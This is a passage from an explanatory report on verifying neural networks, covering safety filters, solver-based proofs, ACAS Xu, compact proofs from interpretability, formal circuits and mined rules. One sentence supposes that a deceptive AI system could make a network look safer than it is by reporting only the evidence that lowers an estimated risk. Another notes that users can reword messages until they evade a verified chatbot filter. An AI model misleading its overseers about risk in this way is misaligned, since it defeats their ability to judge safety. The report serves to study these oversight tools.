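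In a simulated navigation task, Mootz and colleagues compared three ways to use safety labels: training a classifier on an existing world model, adding the labels to the world model's own training, and training a separate encoder for safety alone. The separate encoder had the lowest overlap and refused the fewest safe actions. An extra encoder can recover information that the first one discarded, but not information that the sensors never recorded, such as the temperature of the wax.

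Setting the filter's threshold on held-out unsafe examples can give every design in that comparison the same statistical guarantee. Mootz and colleagues prove that if new hazards resemble those examples and the backup controller works, the probability of leaving the recoverable states in a single step is at most a chosen level. A level of 1% requires at least 99 unsafe examples. Over 100 steps, the 1% limits add up to 100%, which guarantees nothing, although the real risk may be much lower because most proposed actions are not hazardous. An inductive invariant avoids this accumulation because its proof allows no exceptions at any step.

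## What it takes to verify a candidate

A proof that a rule has no exceptions must cover every input in the rule's domain. There are usually too many inputs to test one at a time, so a solver searches for a counterexample. If it shows that none exists, the rule is true. Gopinath and colleagues checked their on/off rules with Reluplex, an early solver for ReLU networks, and Prophecy uses a later one, Marabou.

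### How the search works

In the toy network, checking "p on and q off implies class 1" means searching for numbers *a* and *b* that satisfy three conditions: *a* − *b* > 0 (p is on), *a* + *b* ≤ 0 (q is off) and r ≤ s (class 1 doesn't win). The conditions on p and q make p equal to *a* − *b* and q equal to zero, so r = ReLU(0.5p) and s = ReLU(−0.5p). ReLU bends at zero, and standard methods for linear inequalities can't handle the bend, but ReLU is linear on either side of it. The solver therefore splits the problem according to whether each neuron is on or off:

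- If r is off, then 0.5p ≤ 0, but p is positive.
- If r and s are both on, then −0.5p > 0, which is also impossible.
- If r is on and s is off, then r = 0.5p and s = 0, so r ≤ s again requires 0.5p ≤ 0.

Every case contradicts p > 0, so there is no counterexample.

For the false candidate "p on implies class 1", the solver also has to split on q. In one of the new cases, p, q and s are on and r is off. The conditions for that case reduce to p > 0 and q > 5p, which p = 1 and q = 7 satisfy. Those values correspond to the input (4, 3), the counterexample from earlier.

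The search can also run out of time, leaving it unknown whether the rule is true. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) distinguishes complete methods, which reach a definite answer given enough time, from incomplete ones, which are faster but may return "unknown". Both kinds can be sound, since "unknown" is not a false claim.

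### Why it can take so long

Each ReLU neuron can double the number of cases, so a network with n neurons has up to 2ⁿ activation patterns. The toy network has at most 16. For a network with 300 neurons, the limit has 91 digits.

Every known method for verifying ReLU networks takes exponential time in the worst case, because the problem is NP-complete. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes a set of test problems by Edoardo Manino that shows why. The set turns logic puzzles with up to 100 true-or-false variables into small networks. Each input stands for one variable, with 0 for false and 1 for true. One output reaches 1 if the inputs solve the puzzle, and another becomes positive if any input is something other than 0 or 1. Finding an input that makes the first output 1 without making the second positive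 is the same as solving the puzzle, so a method that verified every network quickly would also solve every such puzzle quickly, which no known method does.

In practice, solvers can skip most cases by showing that some neurons never change state in the domain. Suppose we want to prove that the toy network picks class 1 whenever *a* is between 1 and 2 and *b* is between −1 and 0.4. In this box, p is between 0.6 and 3 and q is between 0 and 2.4. The simplest bounding method uses only these ranges. It combines the lowest p with the highest q, which gives a lower bound of −0.18 for 0.5p − 0.2q, the sum that goes into r. A negative input would turn r off, so the method can't confirm that class 1 wins.

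But the lowest p requires *a* = 1 and the highest q requires *a* = 2, so they can't occur together. A more careful method keeps the sum as a formula in the original inputs, 0.3*a* − 0.7*b*, whose lowest value in the box is 0.02. By the same method, the sum going into s is always negative. Neuron r is therefore always on and s is always off, which proves that class 1 wins everywhere in the box without the need to split it.

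A neuron is stable if it stays in one state throughout a domain. Duong, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification*, built a solver that looks for newly stable neurons after every split, since each split narrows the domain. It also records combinations of states that led to a contradiction, so that it can avoid them in other branches. Using these techniques along with parallel search and occasional restarts, it solved 12 times as many problems as the solver it was based on.

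### Stepping stones in an aircraft network

A mined rule can also make a larger proof easier. Gopinath and colleagues tested this on ACAS Xu, a system that advises drones on how to avoid other aircraft. They studied one of the 45 neural networks in a version that the US Federal Aviation Administration was exploring. The network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons each and uses the distance, relative angles and speeds of the two aircraft to score five advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

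The network was run on 384,221 inputs, and mining patterns with decision trees took about 45 seconds per layer. One layer 5 pattern for "clear of conflict" holds for 109,417 of the inputs, or 28%.

To prove that every input in a region A gets the advisory B, a solver can prove A ⇒ σ and σ ⇒ B separately, where σ is a pattern in a middle layer. In the toy network, suppose A is the region where *a* is between 1 and 2 and *b* is between −3 and −2. In this region, *a* − *b* is positive and *a* + *b* is never positive, so p is on and q is off. The rule already proved then gives class 1. Only the first layer needs a new proof, and the proof of the rule can be reused for any other region that satisfies the same pattern.

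Gopinath and colleagues chose three properties that require the advisory "clear of conflict" throughout a stated region. Property 1 concerns a distant aircraft within certain ranges of angle, heading and speed, and Reluplex took 31 minutes to prove it directly. All 195 training inputs from this region with the correct advisory satisfied the mined pattern.

Proving that the pattern guarantees the advisory, however, required strengthening it by fixing the states of 48 of the layer's 50 neurons. That proof took five minutes, and proving that every input in the region satisfies the strengthened pattern took another two. These times exclude about four and a half minutes of mining across all layers.

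The proof therefore uses a stronger pattern than the one with a support of 109,417. Fixing more neurons can only lower the support, and the paper does not report the stronger pattern's support. It must be at least 195, because the proof shows that the pattern holds throughout the region. That was enough for Property 1, but the original support is weak evidence of how useful the stronger pattern would be elsewhere.

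The other two properties cover larger regions, and the mined pattern held on only 69% of the relevant training inputs for Property 2 and 58% for Property 3. It couldn't serve as a single intermediate step, so Gopinath and colleagues used it to split the verification into smaller checks. For each training input in the region that satisfied the pattern, they recorded the on/off state of every neuron up to layer 5. They then checked that the network outputs "clear of conflict" for all inputs in the region with the same states. Finally, they found a box inside each of these smaller areas and ran more checks on the parts of the region outside the boxes.

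| Property | Direct proof | Proof using mined patterns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 minutes | 7 minutes in total |
| 2 | No answer after 12 hours | 1 hour for the recorded states, then parallel jobs of up to 2 hours 10 minutes |
| 3 | 5 hours | 6 minutes for the recorded states, then parallel jobs of up to 1 hour 30 minutes |

Only the times for Property 1 are directly comparable. For the other two, the table compares a single run with the longest of many parallel jobs, whose combined computing time could be much greater. The experiment ran on an eight-core server, so if there were more than eight jobs, even the total waiting time could have exceeded the time for the longest job. Dividing the regions into boxes without mining might also have helped, but the experiment doesn't test that. Still, getting an answer for Property 2 at all is a real gain.

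### What the digit proofs cover

Gopinath and colleagues also tried to prove the two rules for digits that Prophecy had mined. The network is small, with 32 and 10 neurons in its last two layers. Prophecy proved the rule for the digit 5 in 15 seconds.

The rule has 12 conditions on the layer of 10 neurons, which appears to be the output layer, with one score per digit. It requires the score for 5 to be above 2,202.6 and sets upper limits on the other scores. For eight of the nine rival digits, the limit is below 2,202.6 (for 0, it is 888.6). If these are the output scores, the limits guarantee that 5 scores higher than those eight digits, whatever the rest of the network computes.

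The exception is 9, whose score can be as high as 2,664. The conditions alone would allow 9 to win, so the solver had to rule this out using either the network's weights or the box that Prophecy draws around the observed data, here 4,332 training images. A new image is outside the box if even one of its 784 pixels is brighter than in every training image or darker than in every one. The proof may therefore cover far fewer images than the rule does.

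The rule for the digit 2 uses the on/off states of neurons in the layer of 32. In the first round, Marabou proved that none of the digits from 4 to 9 can outscore 2 anywhere in the box, but it timed out on 0, 1 and 3. The whole process took 20 minutes. This partial guarantee could be useful if confusing a 2 with a 7 were much worse than confusing it with a 3.

When some rival labels remain, Prophecy keeps the results it has and shrinks the region only for those labels. The last fallback is a single training image, where the check is guaranteed to succeed. A final success could therefore mean that the label 2 beats six rivals throughout a box but beats the other three on only one image.

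### Judging a proof

The aircraft and digit cases suggest four criteria for a verified candidate: soundness, domain size, non-triviality and relevance.

A sound verification method never accepts a false statement, but the program that implements it can have bugs. VNN-COMP, an annual competition for network verifiers, therefore gives 10 points for a correct answer and takes away 150 for a wrong one. Ladner and colleagues describe one set of problems with hidden counterexamples that standard attacks are unlikely to find. These problems can expose a verifier that wrongly claims a proof. Manino's logic puzzles serve the same purpose, because he knows the answers in advance.

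Rounding also threatens soundness. Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers as they run a network, and the result can depend on the software and the order of operations. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a tiny amount, so one verifier could prove a property while another got credit for refuting it. The 2026 competition required the input to satisfy the limits exactly, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that cases very close to a boundary can still be either proved or refuted. Rounding is less likely to affect a proof with a comfortable margin. In the toy box, r exceeds s by at least 0.02, which is far larger than normal rounding error.

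Domain size is how much of the input space a proof covers. The best practical measure is the share of new, realistic inputs that fall inside the domain. Support in the training data can be misleading, because the solver may have checked only a strengthened rule or a box. Patterns that fix many neurons can also be very narrow. In the aircraft network, Gopinath and colleagues proved 3,600 patterns that fix neuron states up to layer 5, at about a minute each. These patterns came from 5,532 inputs, about one and a half per pattern.

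At the other extreme, a proof can cover every state a system might be in. In one set of problems in the 2026 competition, verifiers must prove that a learned safe region excludes unsafe states and that the system can't leave that region. These are the conditions for the safe sets in the previous section, and verifiers must check them over the whole bounded state space. They can attempt this because the nine control tasks have only two to six state variables and the networks have at most about 4,000 weights.

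A rule is trivial if it is true but carries little or no information. This happens, for example, when no input satisfies the precondition. In the toy network, r is on only if q is less than 2.5 times p, and s is on only if q is more than 5 times p, so r and s can't both be on. A solver would therefore prove both "r and s on implies class 1" and "r and s on implies class 2". Finding one input that satisfies the precondition rules out this problem. Mined patterns normally pass this check because they come from real inputs, but a person or language model can easily write an impossible precondition.

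A rule can also be trivial because its precondition nearly repeats its postcondition, as in most of the digit 5 rule. One way to detect this is to check whether the rule still holds when the solver ignores all layers before the one the rule describes. If it does, the rule does not describe how the network gets from an image to those activations. Such a rule may be acceptable as a stepping stone, where another proof covers the earlier layers, but it is a poor explanation of the network.

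The last criterion, relevance, is whether the rule helps establish the safety property people care about. The strengthened aircraft pattern is relevant because it helped prove a property people had already chosen. The digit rules are less relevant than they first appear. Prophecy mined them from images the network classified correctly, so the original postcondition was that the network outputs "5" and the image shows a 5. As with the class patterns, the solver can check only the network's output.

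A true rule can even describe a fault. When only two input dimensions vary, the method in *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) calculates in seconds exactly which inputs produce each advisory in an ACAS Xu network, without guessing candidates. The resulting map shows a band of positions behind and to the left of the drone where the network advises a weak left turn, towards the other aircraft. A miner could propose the rule "in this band, the advisory is weak left", and a solver could prove it, but the rule would be evidence that the network is unsafe.

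### What current verifiers can handle

Verifiers have improved a great deal since Reluplex, which took hours on the aircraft network and, for some checks, took days or never finished. VNN-COMP 2026 limits each ACAS Xu problem to 116 seconds. The field is also growing, with eleven teams submitting tools in 2026, up from the eight that took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

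The networks in the 2026 competition range from at most a few thousand weights to 138 million. Organisers choose these problems for verifiers to attempt, so a network's inclusion doesn't mean that anyone can verify it reliably. The number of weights is also a poor guide to difficulty. Some problems for the largest network, the image classifier VGG-16, are easier than its size suggests because they allow changes to only one pixel. Another set of problems includes pairs of networks that compute exactly the same outputs, but one network in each pair is harder to verify because its designers deliberately made stable neurons unstable.

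What a verifier can prove therefore depends on how many neurons can change state in the domain and how tightly it can bound them. Some methods train a network so that simple bounds on its neurons stay tight, which makes later proofs easier. A developer who plans to verify a model can use these methods, but they don't help with a model that is already trained.

A verifier can run out of memory before it runs out of time. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, runs on graphics processors, and Vorobyov and Ilyushin note that the weights of one very wide layer can take up 4 GB before the verifier stores any of its own working data. They tried two ways to divide the work between two processors. The first roughly halved peak memory but replaced some carefully computed bounds with simpler range-based ones. The results were still sound, but on a network with six layers of 256 neurons, the output bounds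 moved by as much as 792, which would make most proofs impossible. The second gave exactly the same bounds as a single processor and saved 34% to 39% of peak memory on wide networks. When the verifier also splits on neuron states, most of the memory goes to settings it stores for each neuron, so dividing up the weights doesn't remove the main bottleneck.

Language models add a further difficulty because they are transformers, networks that use attention to move information between tokens. Attention multiplies activations together and then applies softmax, which uses exponentials to turn scores into weights that add up to 1. A verifier can split a ReLU into two linear cases, on and off, but no finite number of splits makes attention exactly linear. It has to use approximate bounds for attention instead, and the errors can build up from layer to layer.

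The transformers in VNN-COMP 2026 are correspondingly small. Ladner and colleagues describe two image classifiers, one with two layers and one with three. The designers kept both networks shallow and narrow to make verification feasible, and each classifies only about 60% of ordinary images correctly. For each image, the verifier has 100 seconds to prove that the label stays the same when every pixel can change by up to 1/255 of its range. The problem set excludes images with the easiest proofs and images for which an attack had already found a counterexample.

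Researchers are making progress on the bounds. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, report tighter ranges than earlier methods, with a larger advantage in deeper networks. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) optimises the softmax step exactly. But the gap between a three-layer image classifier and Llama2-7B, one of the models in the Safety Polytope tests, is still very large. Llama2-7B is a transformer and has about 50 times as many weights as VGG-16.

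Mining doesn't face the same limit, because it only requires running the model and recording activations. Gopinath and colleagues used Prophecy to mine rules from a layer with 263,168 activation values in a model that matches images to text. They tested those rules on sample images but did not report proofs. A miner can therefore produce candidates for large models that no current solver can check.

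One way around this is to verify a small component attached to a language model. The competition includes classifiers that could screen messages for a chatbot, for example by recognising when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. A language model first turns each sentence into a vector, and a network with 128 hidden neurons classifies a 30-number version of it. The designers reword a sentence in many ways and draw the smallest box that contains all the resulting vectors. The verifier then tries to prove that every point in the box gets the right label. This is a manageable problem, with a limit of 20 seconds per box. But the proof starts from the vector, so it doesn't show that the language model will put the next rewording inside the box. A user who wants to evade the filter can keep rewording a message until its vector falls outside.

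A solver could check a probe on a language model's activations in the same way, but the proof would have the same gap. Closing it requires a proof about the part of the model that produces the activations. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) does this for one mechanism in a model the size of GPT-2, an early language model, by replacing the mechanism with a short program and limiting the domain to 1,280 fixed prompts. This does not verify the original GPT-2, a limit stated in the paper.

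## Proofs built from an explanation of the mechanism

A solver works through a network's cases without using an explanation of how the network gets its answers. Someone who has that explanation may see that thousands of the cases are alike and write a much shorter proof. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using transformers small enough that they could also check every possible input.

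### A transformer that finds the largest number

Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers to output the largest number in a list of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are 64⁴, or 16,777,216, possible inputs. Each transformer has a single layer with one attention head and no ReLU neurons. On average, the transformers were right on 99.92% of inputs.

The researchers split each transformer into three parts. The first determines how much attention each number in the list receives. The second turns the numbers, weighted by that attention, into scores for the 64 possible answers. The third lets the last number affect the scores without going through attention.

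They found that the transformers attend more to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. In the list (10, 12, 3, 11), 12 therefore gets about 73% of the attention, 11 gets 21%, 10 gets 6% and 3 gets almost none, so the copying step favours 12. The order of the numbers and the direct path hardly matter. Copying is unreliable for numbers up to about 6, but only one list in 7,000 contains no larger number.

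### Turning the explanation into a proof

The proof combines a program with a theorem. The program computes a number from a transformer's weights, and by the theorem, this number is never higher than the transformer's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. A wrong explanation can therefore weaken the guarantee but not make it false.

The brute-force baseline runs the transformer on all 16,777,216 inputs. It gives the exact accuracy without any understanding of the mechanism, but it takes about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) arithmetic operations.

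The first shortcut works because attention takes a weighted average. For the list (3, 12, 7, 5), the program checks only lists that keep 12 as the largest number and 5 as the last and contain at most one other number, such as (3, 12, 3, 5) and (7, 12, 7, 5). If the transformer is right on all of these simpler lists, it must be right on the original, so the program has to consider combinations of three numbers instead of four. This "cubic" proof takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force and guarantees an average accuracy of 95.3%. The missing 4.6 percentage points come mostly from lists that the transformer gets right but the proof can't cover, for instance because the transformer fails on one of the simpler lists.

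Proofs that require less computation use more of the explanation. Numbers far below the largest receive little attention, so the program can put them in one group and assume the worst case for all of them. It counts a list as an error if another number is too close to the largest.

The program also saves time by finding the worst case for different parts of the score separately, but this can be far too pessimistic. Suppose one part is 0 or 10 depending on some number in the list, and another is 0 or −10 depending on the same number, so that the two always cancel. The separate worst cases are 0 and −10, which add up to −10, but the true total is always 0. Gross and colleagues reduce this problem by moving the average of one part into the other before taking the worst cases.

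They tried 102 proof strategies in all. The table shows six of them, with guarantees averaged over the 151 transformers.

| Proof | Operations (nearest power of 2) | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Grouping small numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Grouping, without moving averages | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Grouping, with simplified attention scores | 2²² | 67.5% |
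| Grouping, with attention matrices simplified separately | 2²¹ | 31.6% |

The last two proofs save little or no computation at this size, but the computation they need grows more slowly as the model gets larger.

These guarantees are about average accuracy, so they aren't invariants themselves. But the program computes each one by counting the lists on which it has proved the answer right, and the rule "the output is the largest number" holds for all of those lists. A guarantee of 95.3% leaves about 790,000 lists on which the transformer might be wrong, and an attacker could pick any of them. The proofs also assume exact arithmetic, and Gross and colleagues leave rounding errors to future work.

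These proofs save much more computation on longer lists. Gross and colleagues trained another 604 transformers on lists of up to 20 numbers. At that length, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, or 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof took under two minutes and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 88.4%.

### Why small errors add up

The steep drop in the last row of the table comes from what Gross and colleagues call "structureless errors". The attention scores are the product of four matrices. The explanation accounts for the dominant pattern in that product, and the rest looks like noise.

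In one transformer, the researchers removed the main patterns and found that, for any given last number, the remaining noise never changed the difference between two attention scores by more than 1.85. This is harmless, because the scores of neighbouring numbers, such as 11 and 12, are about 7 apart on the same scale. But measuring the noise directly meant multiplying out the four matrices, the computationally heavy step that a shorter proof needs to avoid. When they bounded each matrix separately and multiplied the bounds, the limit rose to 43. A faster way to bound each matrix gave 2,732, which is more than the entire range of scores for the numbers 0 to 63.

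This is because each entry in the product is a sum of 32³, or 32,768, terms. Suppose every term is either +ε or −ε. If the signs are random, most of the terms cancel and the sum is typically around √32,768 × ε, or 181ε. If all the signs agree, it is 32,768ε. A proof has to allow for this second case unless someone can show why it doesn't happen, and each further multiplication widens the gap. Gross and colleagues suspect that often no short explanation of why the errors cancel would be understandable to people.

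One better bounding method lowered the limit to 5.7 without multiplying out all four matrices, but making the amount of computation proportional to the number of weights raised it again to 97.

### Proofs as a test of explanations

Researchers usually test an explanation by ablation, which means replacing the parts of the network it leaves out with zeros or averages and checking whether the behaviour persists. A compact proof is a stricter test because it assumes the worst possible values for those parts. If the guaranteed performance is still high, the explanation must have captured most of what matters.

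The results fit this reasoning. Proofs that reduce the attention scores to their dominant pattern gave higher guarantees for transformers in which that pattern was more dominant. But across all the strategies, proofs that used more understanding of the mechanism gave lower guarantees, because they were also shorter and discarded more detail. Brute force gives the tightest bound without explaining anything, so a fair score has to count both the length of a proof and the tightness of its bound.

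Such a score also misses any understanding that doesn't reduce computation. Gross and colleagues note that their proof didn't need the most readable fact about the dominant pattern, that attention rises steadily with the size of the number. An automatic search for short proofs might therefore never report it. They also acknowledge that their proofs didn't lead to qualitatively new insights.

A follow-up paper, *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), studied transformers that add two numbers *a* and *b* on a clock with 59 hours, so that 40 + 30 gives 11. Earlier researchers had described the inputs and outputs of the transformers' layer of 512 ReLU neurons, but could establish what the layer does only by running it on every input.

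The transformers represent numbers as angles at several frequencies. Yip and colleagues found that each neuron works mainly at one frequency *k*, and that the angle at its output is almost exactly twice the angle φ at its input. This suggested that the layer approximates an integral:

∫ ReLU[cos(*k*(*a* + *b*)/2 + φ)] · cos(*kc* + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)),

where φ runs from −π to π and *c* is a possible answer. The right-hand side is largest when *c* equals *a* + *b* on the clock, so the correct answer gets the highest score. Each neuron contributes one thin rectangle to the area under the curve. At one frequency, the rectangles were 0.054 radians apart on average, which means about 116 of them around the circle.

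The proof bounds the error using only the spacing of the rectangles and the steepness of the curve. The computation is proportional to the number of neurons plus the number of possible answers, and does not require trying all 3,481 input pairs. Yip and colleagues report "non-vacuous" bounds, meaning the error is provably smaller than the quantity being estimated. This is a modest standard, and the bounds apply to the output of the ReLU layer, not to the accuracy of the whole transformer. The researchers found the same mechanism in another 150 transformers.

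They also explained why these models' scores were better than expected, given that the signal at frequency *k* vanishes when *k*(*a* − *b*) is close to π. The transformers compensate with a second frequency, 2*k*, where the signal for the same inputs is at full strength.

### Circuits that provably match the network

An explanation often takes the form of a circuit. Researchers usually check a circuit by setting every component outside it to zero and comparing its output with the full network's on sample inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) replaces the samples with a proof over a continuous region of inputs.

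In the toy network from earlier sections, the circuit made up of p and r, with q and s set to zero, would pass a test on the input (1, −1). Both q and s are already zero there, so the circuit gives class 1 the same score as the full network. But the box where *a* is between 1 and 2 and *b* is between −1 and 0.4 also contains (2, 0.4), where the network's score for class 1 is 0.32 and the circuit's is 0.8. If the circuit is allowed to be off by at most 0.3, this input is a counterexample.

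To search for such cases, Hadad and colleagues join the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input. A solver then tries to prove that the two outputs stay within the allowed difference. The method starts from the full network, removes one component at a time, and restores it if the proof fails.

They tested this on four image networks. Components are single neurons in the digit network and filters (groups of neurons that apply the same weights across an image) in the others. Each circuit had to match the network on three images and on every version of them in which each pixel changes only slightly. The last column shows how many of the circuits found by sampling did so.

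| Network's task | Components | Circuit size, by sampling | Circuit size, by proof | Sampled circuits that matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 31 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% |
| Everyday objects | 72 | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% |
| Aircraft taxiing | 8 | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% |

The circuits found by proof all match by construction and are only slightly larger than those found by sampling. However, each takes between 3 and 50 minutes to find on average, compared with less than a second for sampling.

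The guarantee also has a gap in the three classification tasks. It limits only how far the circuit's score for the correct class can differ from the network's, so the circuit could still choose another class. When Hadad and colleagues limited the difference for all ten digit scores, the average circuit grew to 28.1 of the 31 neurons. With the original criterion, allowing pixel changes of 0.05 instead of 0.01 increased the average to 28.8. In both cases the circuit includes about nine-tenths of the network, so it explains little.

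Setting the other components to zero is also arbitrary, because the network might never produce that combination of activations. Hadad and colleagues therefore define a second guarantee, robustness to patching, which requires the circuit's output on the sample inputs to stay close to the network's when the other components take any values that inputs in the region can produce. In the toy network, q can take any value from 0 to 2.4 in the box. Varying q over this range with the input held at (1, −1) can lower the score for class 1 from 1 to 0.52, so the circuit fails this test too.

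Between 38% and 58% of the circuits found by setting the other components to zero passed the patching test, depending on the network. When average activations were used instead of zeros, between 33% and 63% passed. In the digit network, the circuits that were proved robust to patching had 17 neurons, compared with 20 for those found with zeros. For the everyday objects, every method kept about 65 of the 72 filters, so none simplified the network much.

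### How small is a minimal circuit?

Hadad and colleagues distinguish four grades of minimality and illustrate them with a small logic network. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which are each 0 or 1, and six components:

- v₁ = x₂
- v₂ = v₃ = x₁
- v₄ = v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂
- v₆ = 0

XOR gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. The network combines all six components with XOR, so identical components cancel and the output is always x₂.

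| Grade | Requirement for a matching circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some component breaks the match | All six |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No smaller circuit matches | v₁ |

The paper's example of the weakest grade is the first five components, but removing any one of them breaks the match, so they are locally minimal too. The last two rows also show that two matching circuits can share no components.

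A search that removes one component at a time can get stuck at the circuit {v₁, v₂, v₃} because it never tries removing v₂ and v₃ together. This can't happen if adding components to a matching circuit never breaks the match. Hadad and colleagues prove that their two guarantees together have this property under certain conditions. One condition is that if different inputs in the patching region each produce some of a set of activations, a single input must produce them all.

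This condition is hard to meet. In the toy box, as shown earlier, no input produces both the lowest p and the highest q. Without the condition, the theorem doesn't rule out a much smaller circuit inside the one the search returns.

The same property would give a lower limit on circuit size. If removing a group of components from the full network breaks the match, every matching circuit must include at least one member of that group. In tests on 50 digit images, some circuits found by the one-at-a-time search were as small as this limit allows.

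### From a network to a program

A program is easier than a circuit to read and to verify with ordinary software tools. Gross and colleagues mention concurrent work by Eric Michaud and others that automatically extracts programs from two-dimensional recurrent networks. But a proof about an extracted program applies to the network only where the two are equivalent, and a program that matches the network on short sequences may still differ from it on longer ones.

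Suppose a recurrent network reads a sequence of zeros and ones and reports whether the number of ones so far is odd. Its hidden state h starts at 0, and each new input x changes h to 0.98 × |h − x|. The network reports "odd" if h is above 0.5. If the 0.98 were 1, h would flip between 0 and 1 whenever x is 1, so the obvious program to extract is "keep one bit and flip it whenever the input is 1".

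This program agrees with the network on every sequence of up to 34 steps. A test on all sequences of length 20 would find no difference, and a solver could prove there is none at that length. But if the input is a 1 followed by 34 zeros, h shrinks to 0.49, and the network outputs "even" while the program correctly outputs "odd".

Proving equivalence at every length would need an inductive invariant that links the two systems, such as "h is always within 0.1 of the program's bit". That condition fails here because the error can grow at each step. A network that pushed h back towards 0 or 1 after every step could satisfy it.

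### Estimates instead of worst cases

Gross and colleagues suggest that estimating what typically happens, instead of assuming the worst, might be one way around structureless errors. They cite *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, a 2022 paper by Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu, which proposes treating quantities as unrelated until someone points out a connection, and then revising the estimate. The paper comes from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that also funded the research on compact proofs. In the example with 32,768 terms, presuming that the signs are unrelated would give an estimate of about 181ε, while the worst-case bound is 32,768ε.

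This is called a heuristic argument. Its presumptions are explicit, so people can challenge them, and it doesn't require an explanation of why noise cancels. Unlike testing, it can use the network's structure to estimate the chance of a failure too rare to appear in any sample.

But the presumptions may be false. Suppose two probes each miss 1% of requests for weapon instructions. If their errors are unrelated, both will miss about one request in 10,000. If the same unusual wording causes both probes to fail, both will miss one in 100, and an attacker who finds that wording can use it every time. Training can link errors in this way because it adjusts all of a network's weights together.

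Giving up proof also removes a sound checker's protection against an unreliable miner. A valid proof stays valid as people learn more, but a heuristic estimate can rise or fall with each new connection pointed out. A deceptive AI system could therefore make a network look safer than it is by truthfully reporting only the connections that lower the estimated risk.

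## Candidates that fit the sample or a proxy

Solvers cannot check most candidates mined from large models, so people have to judge them by data, which can mislead in two ways. A rule can fit the recorded inputs by luck and fail on new ones, as "p on implies class 1" did when the sample lacked (4, 3). A rule can also hold on new inputs but describe a proxy, something that tends to accompany what people care about. For example, the weapons feature imagined earlier might respond to the word "bomb" rather than to weapons in general. A rule about that feature could then be true, and even proved, without covering a request for nerve gas.

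Fresh data or a proof can expose a lucky fit. Neither reveals a proxy unless someone also checks what the feature responds to.

### How a search finds perfect rules by chance

If independent coin flips decided each label and whether each neuron is on for each input, no neuron would carry information about any label. On 10 inputs, a given neuron would still have a 1 in 1,024 chance of being on for exactly the inputs labeled unsafe, and the same chance of being on for exactly the inputs labeled safe. Either result would look like a perfect rule, so a layer with 263,168 neurons should produce about 514 meaningless rules that look perfect (2 × 263,168 / 1,024). Each additional input halves the expected number, so on 20 inputs it is only about 0.5.

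A modest sample is therefore enough if each rule only tests whether one neuron is on. But Prophecy can also choose thresholds and combine conditions, which vastly increases the number of possible rules.

Gopinath and colleagues ran Prophecy on a layer of this size in CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images to captions. CLIP classified 5,173 pictures as cars or trucks with about 98% accuracy. Prophecy then searched for rules that predict when CLIP is correct, using 97 images that CLIP had misclassified and 400 that it had classified correctly. The percentages in the paper imply that 348 of these images were used for mining and 149 for testing.

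The rule for misclassification sets thresholds on three neurons. It matched 21 training images, all of which CLIP had misclassified. It also matched 11 test images, but CLIP had misclassified only four of them (36%), close to its 33% error rate on the whole test set. The rule for correct classification has six conditions and had no exceptions among its 277 training matches. On the test images it was right 67.0% of the time, almost the same as CLIP's overall test accuracy of 67.1%. These results don't support the claim by Gopinath and colleagues that the rules "show potential" for capturing the logic behind the model's behaviour.

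Three conditions can match 21 images, all of them misclassified, by luck alone, because there are so many possible sets of conditions. The probability that CLIP misclassified all of 21 randomly chosen training images is about 1 in 10²⁰. But 348 images allow 347 thresholds on each neuron, and a condition can require values above or below the threshold. That makes about 183 million possible conditions and 10²⁴ possible sets of three. If the neurons were unrelated to the labels and to each other, about 1% of those sets would match exactly 21 images, and about 100 of them would match only misclassified images. A decision tree examines only a small fraction of the sets, but it chooses each condition to make the groups purer, so it is more likely to find one of these chance matches than a random search of the same size.

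In a second experiment, Prophecy mined separate rules for cars and trucks. None of the four rules in the table had an exception in training. The last column shows how often a rule would be right if it recognised the vehicle perfectly but contained no information about CLIP's errors.

| What the rule predicts | Right on test images | Share of all test images | Share of test images of that vehicle |
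|---|---|---|---|
| Car, misclassified | 1 of 5 (20%) | 14% | 30% |
| Car, classified correctly | 26 of 44 (59%) | 34% | 70% |
| Truck, classified correctly | 27 of 46 (59%) | 34% | 64% |
| Truck, misclassified | 3 of 7 (43%) | 19% | 36% |

These rules beat the overall shares, but all four include a condition on the same neuron. Both car rules require its value to be at most −2.909, and both truck rules require it to be higher, so this condition probably separates cars from trucks. Only one rule beats the last column, and it matched only seven images. The rules may therefore distinguish cars from trucks without detecting errors.

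### What held-out data can establish

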